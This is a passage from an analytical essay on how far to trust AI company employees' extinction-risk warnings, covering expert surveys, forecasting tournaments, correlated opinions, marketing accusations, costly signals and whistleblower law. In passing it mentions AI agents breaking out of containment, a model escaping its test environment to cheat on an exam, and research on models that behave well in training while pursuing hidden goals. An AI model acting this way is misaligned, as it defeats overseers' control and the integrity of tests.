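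The 2022 tournament was smaller, but its participants discussed the questions in teams over several months and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they used "reciprocal scoring", where forecasters earn points for predicting what other forecasters will say. The people who did best at this also gave lower extinction risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% by 2100, but that group was only five people. It's also unclear whether being good at predicting other forecasters' answers has much to do with being good at predicting the future.

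The institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The early results covered topics such as electricity use and working hours. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel made forecasts about catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports. The question was again about the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This time the experts answered it twice, once for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and once for a world where by then it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

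| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 5% |
| 661 AI authors, 2023 (the same survey) | The same, because humans can't control AI | None given | 10% |
| 655 AI authors, 2023 (the same survey) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | Extinction | By 2050 / by 2100 | 1.1% / 3% |
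| Superforecasters, 2022 (the same tournament) | Extinction | By 2050 / by 2100 | 0.03% / 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | More than 10% of people die | By 2050 / by 2100 | 1% / 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress (the same panel) | More than 10% of people die | By 2050 / by 2100 | 5% / 10% |

The last row is the most useful comparison with Hubinger's figure. The experts in it answered in mid-2026 and were told to assume roughly the speed of progress that worried employees expect. Their median was half of Hubinger's minimum, even though they were forecasting a broader event than extinction, over a period running to 2050. Some might give higher figures now, because they answered before the Hugging Face breach and the other news of that summer. But disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive can't account for a gap this large, because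 the question specified the speed of progress.

### How the wording moves the answers

The table shows that in the 2023 survey, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about extinction from AI advances in general gave 5%. This is odd because the general case includes loss of control, so it must be at least as likely. Grace and colleagues had assigned the questions at random. Naming a way for the disaster to happen seems to have made it feel more likely. Adding a 100-year limit should have lowered the answer or left it the same, and the median stayed the same.

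The same survey also got different answers to two questions about automation that describe nearly the same thing. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every *task* by 2047, but gave every *occupation* a 50% chance of being fully automatable only by 2116.

Estimates of very small probabilities are even less reliable. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI under different question formats. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, and were much lower when the question included the odds of some other rare events as examples. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Neither answer is much of a guide to what the graduates believed, and it's doubtful that they had a definite belief.

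Even professionals make mistakes with forecasts. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after readers pointed out an error involving a question framed as a "metaprediction", a forecast of what other people will conclude.

This may apply less to Hubinger, who has thought about the subject for years. Grace and colleagues suspect that such people are harder to sway, since respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Still, he chose to speak in percentages and to name a round threshold, and few people who speak in percentages say 0.01%. A reasonable reading of his figure is "somewhere in the tens of percent or not far below", with no finer precision.

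### From a few speakers to thousands of staff

Coxon wrote about what "the people building AI" believe, and readers naturally took the signatures on the July statement as support for that claim. According to a rough count that Mowshowitz reprinted, about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed on the first day. What does that imply about the views of the staff who hadn't signed?

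The signature count should carry very little weight as a measure of how many staff agree with the statement. Suppose that everyone who signed, 4% of staff, agrees with it. If half of those who agree signed, 8% of staff agree. If one in ten signed, 40% agree, and if one in 25 signed, everyone does. The statement also doesn't mention extinction. In this round of warnings, only Hubinger and Neel Nanda have publicly put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, so the number who hold that view could be anywhere from two to nearly all of the roughly 26,000 staff.

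Marks said senior staff are the most concerned, and Anna Wang said Coxon's view was common among her peers. These remarks suggest that the floor is much too low, but people whose friends at work share their worries would probably say the same things.

An anonymous survey would clear most of this up. Four hundred answers from a random sample of employees would be enough to estimate the share to within about five percentage points, if most of the people sampled replied. No frontier AI company appears to have published a survey that asks about extinction. The closest is perhaps *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older anonymous poll of researchers who work on AI risk. A commenter there noted that its estimates were notably higher than those in three earlier anonymous surveys, which isn't surprising given who took it. It can't stand in for a sample of all the engineers, salespeople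 and lawyers at OpenAI.

### Nine witnesses or two?

Nine of the twelve people who made individual statements in 2026 discussed whether AI might kill everyone. How much weight these nine expert opinions should carry depends on how the experts formed them.

Imagine that each of *n* people makes an estimate, that their errors all have the same variance *v*, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* fully independent estimates would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the group is worth:

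*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Nine people with a correlation of 0.6 count as 9/5.8, or about 1.6, independent people. Adding more people barely raises *m*, because it can never exceed 1/*r*. At the same correlation, all 1,300 or so signatories of the July statement would count as about 1.7 independent people.

Nobody has measured the correlation, and 0.6 is only an illustration. At 0.2, the nine would count as about 3.5 independent opinions. But the correlation is probably high, because most of these people work or worked at three companies, they have read the same arguments, and several of them were replying to Coxon or to each other within a day. If the standard argument for extinction risk is flawed, they are probably all making the same mistake.

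(What matters is the correlation between their *errors*. Nine astronomers will agree perfectly about the date of the next eclipse, and that's no reason to count them as one astronomer. They agree because each of them can check the answer, which is what nobody can do with extinction.)

### People who were worried already

People also choose where to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company around AI safety, so we should expect its staff to be unusually worried. Hubinger's job exists because someone thinks alignment is a serious problem.

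An audience at Harvard shows how strong this kind of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to an event on the subject, using almost the same question as Grace's. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced a lot between the two surveys, but most of a tenfold gap must come from who chose to attend.

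The same thing happens among professionals. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with AI training how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, and eighteen people from industry, and only a tenth of those Field emailed replied. In this sample, working in the AI industry did not by itself seem to make people afraid.

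Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Only 21% of the sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Worried researchers could say that sceptics haven't read the research. Sceptics could answer that people don't read up on ideas they find silly. They could also cite Grace's survey, in which 55% of respondents asked the question thought that concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

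Selection also works in the other direction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% is unlikely to take or keep a job at OpenAI. The resignations described earlier removed some of the most frightened employees, and to measure the full effect we would also need to know how many people never applied. It isn't obvious which effect is larger across the industry, although the first is probably larger at Anthropic.

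People who changed their minds are the most informative, because selection can't explain a belief that someone didn't have when they were selected. They include Christiano, who used to expect gradual progress and a good outcome, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In his September post *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) concedes that he was wrong about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was right. Coxon and Hubinger don't say in their statements when they became worried, so it's hard to tell how much of their fear comes from what they saw at work.

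### What do insiders know that others don't?

Working at a frontier company helps with some steps in the argument for extinction much more than with others.

It helps most with the speed of progress, where the companies have a good record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI solved such a problem in September 2026.

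"Almost everyone" is a bit strong. In a separate survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a hard mathematics benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a hacking test. But nobody in either exercise did badly by expecting too much of AI, so employees' claim that things are moving faster than outsiders realise deserves some belief.

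Todd's scores cover capabilities, revenue and similar topics, but not extinction, and they shouldn't be treated as a measure of accuracy about extinction. By 2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares people's accuracy on these with their views about the long run. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts had given 24.6%. The experts, who feared AI more, were therefore less wrong about it. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of extinction risk was close to zero. Accuracy on other questions can't yet be used to identify who is right about extinction.

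Alexander (2026) describes a similar problem with AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but it is still unclear how quickly that skill fades on unusual ones.

The sceptical forecasters' mistake about the speed of AI progress explains part of the gap between their estimates and Hubinger's. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate rose to 1%. When the LEAP experts assumed rapid progress by 2030, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe rose about fivefold. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about alignment and about whether humans could recover if it failed.

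Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence deserves more weight than his percentage, because it's about work he leads. He learns much less from his job about how a superintelligence would kill eight billion people, or whether armies and governments could prevent it.

### The sceptics' best case

Sceptics can start from that last point. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not spell out how AI might wipe out humanity, and a Fortune (2026) headline complained that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question. Killing *everyone* is extremely difficult. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who gave low estimates argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little from hunting them down, and that humans would be defending themselves with the help of other AI systems. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be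 the worst event in history, but it would leave more than seven billion people alive and alert to the danger. In 2026, some of the LEAP experts said they expected smaller disasters to force governments to act well before the death toll got that high.

Sceptics can also point to earlier alarms. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. The probabilities also come from a small circle of people who read each other's work. No one has a track record on this question, and a change of wording can halve the answer. The forecasters with the best general records gave the lowest numbers. On this view, "more than 10%" reflects the culture of a few companies in San Francisco and is very weak evidence about the future.

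This is a strong case, and much of it holds up against the replies. The best reply is Aaronson's. He writes that twenty years ago, sensible sceptics said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment, hacked websites and solved Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026 all of this had happened. Sceptics who are now waiting for some further sign should explain why it would change their minds when the earlier ones didn't. That's a fair argument, and it refutes the idea that powerful AI is a fantasy. It is weaker evidence for extinction, because a model that escapes its test environment to cheat in an exam is still far less capable than one that could overpower humanity.

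The lack of a detailed story about how everyone dies isn't proof of safety. People who lose to a chess computer can't usually say in advance which move will beat them, and the worried forecasters in the tournament made a similar argument. They listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might find methods nobody has listed and would only need to succeed once. But this argument works equally well whatever the true probability is, so it gives no reason to say 10% instead of 1%.

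This suggests counting Hubinger's figure as one serious opinion, and the nine speakers together as perhaps two or three opinions. Their views are good evidence that AI is advancing quickly and that alignment is unsolved. Someone who started from the LEAP experts' numbers should probably raise their estimate in response, but not as high as 10% in a decade.

For many decisions, it may not matter much exactly where they stop. Nate Soares, in remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted, said that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, the authorities would close it immediately. Even a tenth of Hubinger's minimum is a 1% chance that everyone dies within a decade, or about 80 million deaths on average. Nobody would license a power station with that risk. A sceptic can fairly answer that AI may also save many lives, and that 68% of the researchers in Grace's survey thought a good outcome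 more likely than a bad one, so slowing down has a downside too. But to make the risk small enough to ignore, the sceptic needs a figure more like the 0.0001% that superforecasters gave in 2022 for extinction by 2030, and people are worst at estimating probabilities that small.

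## Do the employees mean it, or is it marketing?

The employees' warnings are worth weighing as expert opinion only if the employees believe them. Critics of the AI industry have argued for years that talk of extinction is a way to sell AI, and they repeated the argument within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread.

### The charge

In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published when ChatGPT was four months old, Brian Merchant argued that a chief executive would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him because fear is good for sales. He argued that some people will want to try a machine that might unravel the world. Corporate customers matter more, in his view, and they buy because they fear their competitors will adopt the technology first. Merchant took this last point from the historian David Noble, who found that a similar fear drove much of the factory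 automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that feeds on hype and also adds to it, in a 2021 passage that Belshaw quotes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Richard Seymour applied the word to Coxon and Evan Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argued that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also sounds worth an enormous share of society's money.

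By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that companies worth that much have to be selling the most powerful technology in history. He joked that an AI that can end civilisation can surely handle your work emails.

The other half of the charge is that big AI companies might welcome regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors. OpenAI could afford a safety rule that cost $50 million a year to follow, but the same rule would put most start-ups out of business. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry bends rules to its own benefit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument about AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He drew a comparison with the campaign for Prohibition, in which "Baptists" sincerely believed that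 alcohol was ruining the country, while "Bootleggers" stood to get rich selling it illegally. He cast the believers in AI risk as the Baptists and the chief executives as the Bootleggers, and said that the Bootleggers usually win.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The company's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei also rejected the charge. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) covers the dispute.

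Some critics are mainly concerned that the warnings distract people from other problems. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that they belong to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. For Matt Stoller, in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), the immediate danger is that the people building AI will write the laws that govern them.

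### Most of these critics think the employees are sincere

In the strongest version of the marketing charge, the employees mean what they say and the company still benefits. It hires people who are frightened of AI and lets them talk. Their fear makes the product sound powerful, and it pushes governments towards rules that the company can afford and its smaller rivals can't.

Several of the critics accept that the people giving the warnings mean them. Andreessen wrote of the Baptists, "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, says that the posts aren't just marketing hype and that the people writing them believe what they say. He objects that their belief is no reason for anyone else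 to share it.

So even good evidence that employees are sincere can't refute this version of the charge, though it can refute the cruder version, in which they don't believe their own warnings. Elon Musk came close to making the cruder charge when he called the reaction to Coxon's thread a "psy op" and said someone had long been preparing the groundwork for it. He was replying to a researcher, Parker Thayer, whose argument Ough (2026) sets out in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. Thayer had found that accounts belonging to people worried about extinction amplified the thread in its first minutes. He traced many of them to funding networks connected with Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both investors in Anthropic, and pointed out that a radical AI bill had appeared at almost the same time.

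The investments are real, but people who already agree with a post tend to share it quickly even without coordinating. Thayer's theory is also hard to reconcile with the marketing theory. He thought the purpose was to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion", and Anthropic's investors would be unlikely to want that just before a share sale.

The accusers have interests as well. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated his Prohibition comparison on a podcast the firm sponsors. Musk owns a rival AI company, but he also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he can hardly think the danger itself is invented.

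### How to tell whether someone means it

One of two old tests of sincerity is whether the speaker is making a *statement against interest*, a claim that would harm their own income or standing if people believed it. American courts sometimes admit a second-hand report of such a statement when they would refuse other hearsay, because people seldom make up things that hurt them.

A *costly signal* is an act that would be a large sacrifice for someone who doesn't believe what they say. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973, using the example of job applicants. An employer can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would have found the degree much harder to get.

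Resignation works as a signal because a researcher who believes in the danger loses less by resigning than one who doesn't. Suppose two researchers resign on the same day and give up the same shares. One thinks AI may kill everyone by 2030, so he is giving up money he may not live to spend, and he gets to stop working on something he finds horrifying. The other thinks the idea is silly and gets nothing in return for the fortune he gives up. Resignations are therefore much more likely to come from people like the first.

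Is "AI could kill everyone" a statement against interest? That is exactly what the two sides dispute, but it helps to separate the claim about power from the claim about control. A carmaker might well boast that its car is frighteningly fast. It wouldn't boast that it hasn't worked out the brakes. Hubinger's post contained both kinds of claim, and the admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is much harder to explain as advertising than his 10% is. (A determined critic could say that the missing brakes make the car sound even faster. Perhaps they do to an investor, but a bank deciding whether to let Claude into its systems is likely to hear it differently.)

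### The same words from three speakers

Bayes' rule shows how much the speaker's position matters. Take a listener who wants to know whether a speaker believes that AI could kill everyone. The rule says

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the speaker believes it ÷ chance of it if they don't).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the warning is no evidence of belief, because a non-believer would have been just as likely to give it. **All the numbers in this table are invented** to illustrate the reasoning.

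| Speaker | Chance of the warning if they believe it | Chance if they don't | Ratio | Listener who began at 50% | Listener who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| Current employee | 20% | 4% | 5 | 83% | 56% |
| Person who resigns and then warns | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 95% | 83% |

Chief executives give the warning most often, but theirs is the weakest evidence that the speaker believes it. If the critics are right about sales and regulation, a chief executive who privately thought the danger was nonsense would still have reasons to talk about it, so 30% of the non-believers do. An employee gets little of that benefit and might annoy the boss, so few non-believers give the warning. Hardly any believers resign in public, but a non-believer would almost never do it. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a believer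 is to speak or resign than a non-believer, and that ratio can be high even when both chances are tiny.

The last row is also the most sensitive to its assumptions. If the prospect of fame and a book contract leads 0.5% of non-believers to resign with a dramatic warning, instead of 0.1%, the ratio drops from 20 to 4. The listener who began at 50% then ends at 80%, slightly below the figure for an employee who stayed. So it matters how much attention Coxon expected when he posted, and his exclusive with the Wall Street Journal isn't enough to establish that.

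### What the leavers gave up

Companies like Anthropic pay employees partly in shares, which *vest* (become the employee's own) only after a set time. Coxon told Axios that nothing vests during the first six months at Anthropic, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. Someone who wanted to profit from alarm about AI would surely have stayed another two months for the first shares to vest.

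Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, though no exact figure is public. Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI from his earlier job. It isn't clear how they affect his incentives, because they will lose value if the public turns against AI but gain value if Merchant is right that fear sells.

Coxon also wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The statement alone is almost no evidence, since anyone running a marketing stunt would say the same, but the shares make it believable.

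The best documented case is older. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign its exit agreement, which put nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI later backed down. But the strength of a signal depends on what the person expects to lose when they decide, and Kokotajlo had good reason to think the money was gone. (He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, Alexander reports.)

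Few others have given up as much. Axios observed that people who left earlier, particularly from Google, had worked for years and so presumably kept their stock. Leaving still means losing a salary, but an experienced AI researcher can easily find another job.

Drake Thomas still works at Anthropic. He said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, which vividly expresses his fear. But nobody can offer him that trade, so he loses nothing by saying he would accept it. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do it once Anthropic's share sale brought in billions. That question is a little unfair, since giving up the shares wouldn't improve anyone's chances. Still, we have only Thomas's word, so his remark belongs in the middle row of the table.

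Even the middle row needs careful interpretation. In September, Nolan considered it new that current Anthropic staff publicly backed someone who had quit in protest. Jacobin calls Hubinger's post officially sanctioned. Whether or not anyone approved it beforehand, the company didn't disown it. An Anthropic spokesperson told CNN, in a report that Egypt Independent carried, that the company had "always been transparent" about "unprecedented risks". That is to Anthropic's credit, but it makes speaking up less risky for employees there, so their statements are weaker evidence of sincerity. An OpenAI or Google employee who wrote the same post would probably have been taking a bigger risk.

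### Louder in private than in public

If Coxon is right that senior people soften their language for the press, that counts against the cruder marketing theory. A company that used fear to sell would have its executives sound more worried with reporters than in private.

Hubinger called Coxon correct in a reply to the post that contained this claim, so at least one senior colleague seems to accept it. O'Callahan (2026) makes a more modest case for sincerity in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He says he signed the July statement because he agreed with it, and he believes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that some people prefer to talk about ulterior motives because the alternative is disturbing. That may be so, but it is no easier to check than the motives he is defending.

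### What they believed before they had anything to sell

A statement recorded before the speaker could profit from it is better evidence of their beliefs than anything they say afterwards. Alexander has collected examples, and the best are about Amodei. A 62-page transcript dated 27 October 2013 records him, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussing how to handle the risk from superintelligence. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

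In July 2017, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety as their number grew. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money. The call for pacing that Amodei published in September 2026 is recognisably the same idea. He was voicing it nine years earlier, so he probably didn't make it up to help a share sale.

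Hubinger, too, was writing about AI risk two years before Anthropic existed. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on which he was lead author, describes how a model might behave well in training while pursuing a different goal.

Sam Altman's warnings began closer to the founding of his company. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and by May he was proposing a new AI laboratory to Musk. The laboratory, which became OpenAI, had no product at first, but it needed donors and scientists, and fear of what Google might build was part of its appeal to both. The lack of a product therefore doesn't show that Altman had nothing to gain from the warning.

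What someone believed years ago also can't show what they think today, or why they say it in a particular week. A person can honestly hold a view for thirteen years and at some point notice that it has become useful.

Alexander's other main argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, a successor to the one described earlier, in which 1,580 researchers took part, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He adds that of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio left their old work to warn people, while Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. (Hinton did work at Google until 2023, so he isn't quite the outsider that Alexander makes him.)

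None of this is directly about Coxon or Hubinger, but it changes the listener's starting point. If many academics with nothing to sell hold a belief, it would be surprising if safety researchers at Anthropic were only pretending to hold it, so a listener should begin well above 20%. Alexander concludes that the corporate plot stories are all "clearly false". That is right about the claim that employees are conspiring to lie, but it is too strong for the milder claim that sincere fear has commercial uses.

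### The share sale

Anthropic's planned share sale makes every warning from its staff look more suspicious, and it isn't obvious that it should.

Warnings about extinction can make an AI company seem powerful. If investors hear "this could end the world" as "this could replace every office worker", they will pay more for its shares, and employees who hold shares will get richer. Jacobin points out that years of such warnings haven't hurt business, though business might have grown just as fast, or faster, without them.

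But the sale also gives the same employees a reason to keep quiet. A frightening post might lead to hearings, lawsuits or a ban on training larger models, and any of those could lower the price of the shares they will soon be able to sell. American securities law also limits how a company may promote itself before an offering, so a secret campaign through employees' X accounts would be reckless.

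Anthropic's planned warning to investors about "existential risks to humanity" is weak evidence for either sincerity or marketing. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a risk it knew about, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. A company whose managers privately thought the risk of extinction was absurd might still include the warning because its chief executive and head of alignment had both said such things in public.

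### What staff are free to say

Few of the employees who might speak publicly do so, and contracts have been a major reason. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed.

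Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company would stop using them and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns.

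The "Right to Warn" letter came out on 4 June 2024, two weeks after the climbdown. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, and seven gave their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

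1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested shares or other earned benefits
2. to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation
3. to support open criticism, and let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

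The fourth is the most radical, and it's easy to see why a company would resist it, because it would let an employee decide that the official channels had failed and then release company secrets. But without something like it, employees can publish their conclusions but not their evidence. A researcher may say that he is terrified, for example, but could be sued for publishing the test result that terrified him. This may be one reason the warnings of 2026 seem to include so little detail.

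### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report that an employer is breaking the law. They were little help to the 2024 signatories because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, the risks they feared weren't illegal. Newer laws try to protect people who report such risks.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. The largest companies must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. Late amendments limited the protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that this change disappointed critics. Hubinger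 might qualify, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't. Reports must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone suitable inside the company, so the protection doesn't cover a thread on X.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, puts safety duties on frontier companies but has no whistleblower section. Their staff have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects current and former workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

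Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public if official reports brought no action or the danger is imminent, which is more than the two American states offer. But it protects only reports of broken rules. It is also unlikely to help most of the people who spoke out in 2026, because they work in California or London.

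Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report serious dangers from AI, whether or not those dangers are illegal, and would stop companies from using contracts to take that protection away. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it.

Even a good law is hard to use. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company says it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that coworkers who watch a case like that learn to be careful.

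### How much silence is hidden fear?

The two open letters show roughly how careful people are about speaking out. Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter withheld their names, including all those who still worked at OpenAI. The July 2026 statement was about as safe to sign as such a statement can be, since Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, but 24% of the first-day signatories withheld their names.

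Unvested shares also discourage worried employees from speaking out. Someone whose shares vest in March has a good reason to say nothing until April, and a stronger one if the share price is high. The public therefore hears disproportionately from people who have less to lose, because they are already rich, have a tolerant employer, or have just left. This makes staff seem less alarmed than they are.

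An employee's silence is weak evidence that they don't believe in the danger, so it doesn't show that the silent employees are mostly frightened. In the invented example above, an employee who believes in the danger stays silent 80% of the time and one who doesn't stays silent 96% of the time. A listener who starts out 50% sure that an employee believes in the danger should drop to about 45% after hearing nothing. If legal threats cut the believers' chance of speaking from 20% to 10%, the estimate falls only to 48%. The more dangerous it is to speak, the less anyone can learn from silence, whichever side they are on.

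### Whose sincerity does the evidence cover?

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Kokotajlo and Coxon, because both acted in ways that would have made little financial sense if they were pretending. It is nearly as strong for Hubinger, whose record predates his employer and who made an admission that reflects badly on his own team's progress. The evidence is similar for Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2024 letter while working there. For Thomas, Samuel Marks, Anna Wang and Jason Wolfe, the evidence is mainly their word, given publicly under their own names, and there is no good reason to doubt it.

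Amodei very probably believes in the danger too, given what he said in 2013. He and his company may also choose when and how to mention it with investors and legislators in mind, and a chief executive's public statements are poor evidence either way. The evidence that Altman believes in the danger is similar but weaker.

There is much less evidence about the roughly 1,300 people who signed the July statement. Most of them have said nothing beyond the statement itself, which doesn't mention extinction. The evidence supports no conclusion about the tens of thousands of employees who signed nothing.

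## Why do people who fear extinction keep building AI, and do their companies act on the fear?

Jacob Coxon told *Time* that many of his colleagues stayed in their jobs out of fatalism. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought they should do their own work as safely as they could, even if they saw "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control". Bengio (2026) quotes the interview in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urges those same colleagues to quit.

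Fatalism explains some of the staying. But people who stay also have arguments, and a few of them are good.

### The reasons for staying

Coxon says many people at Anthropic believe that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, so it had better be somebody careful. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrated this argument with rough numbers. A company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds superintelligence first, but only 60% if a rival does, would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

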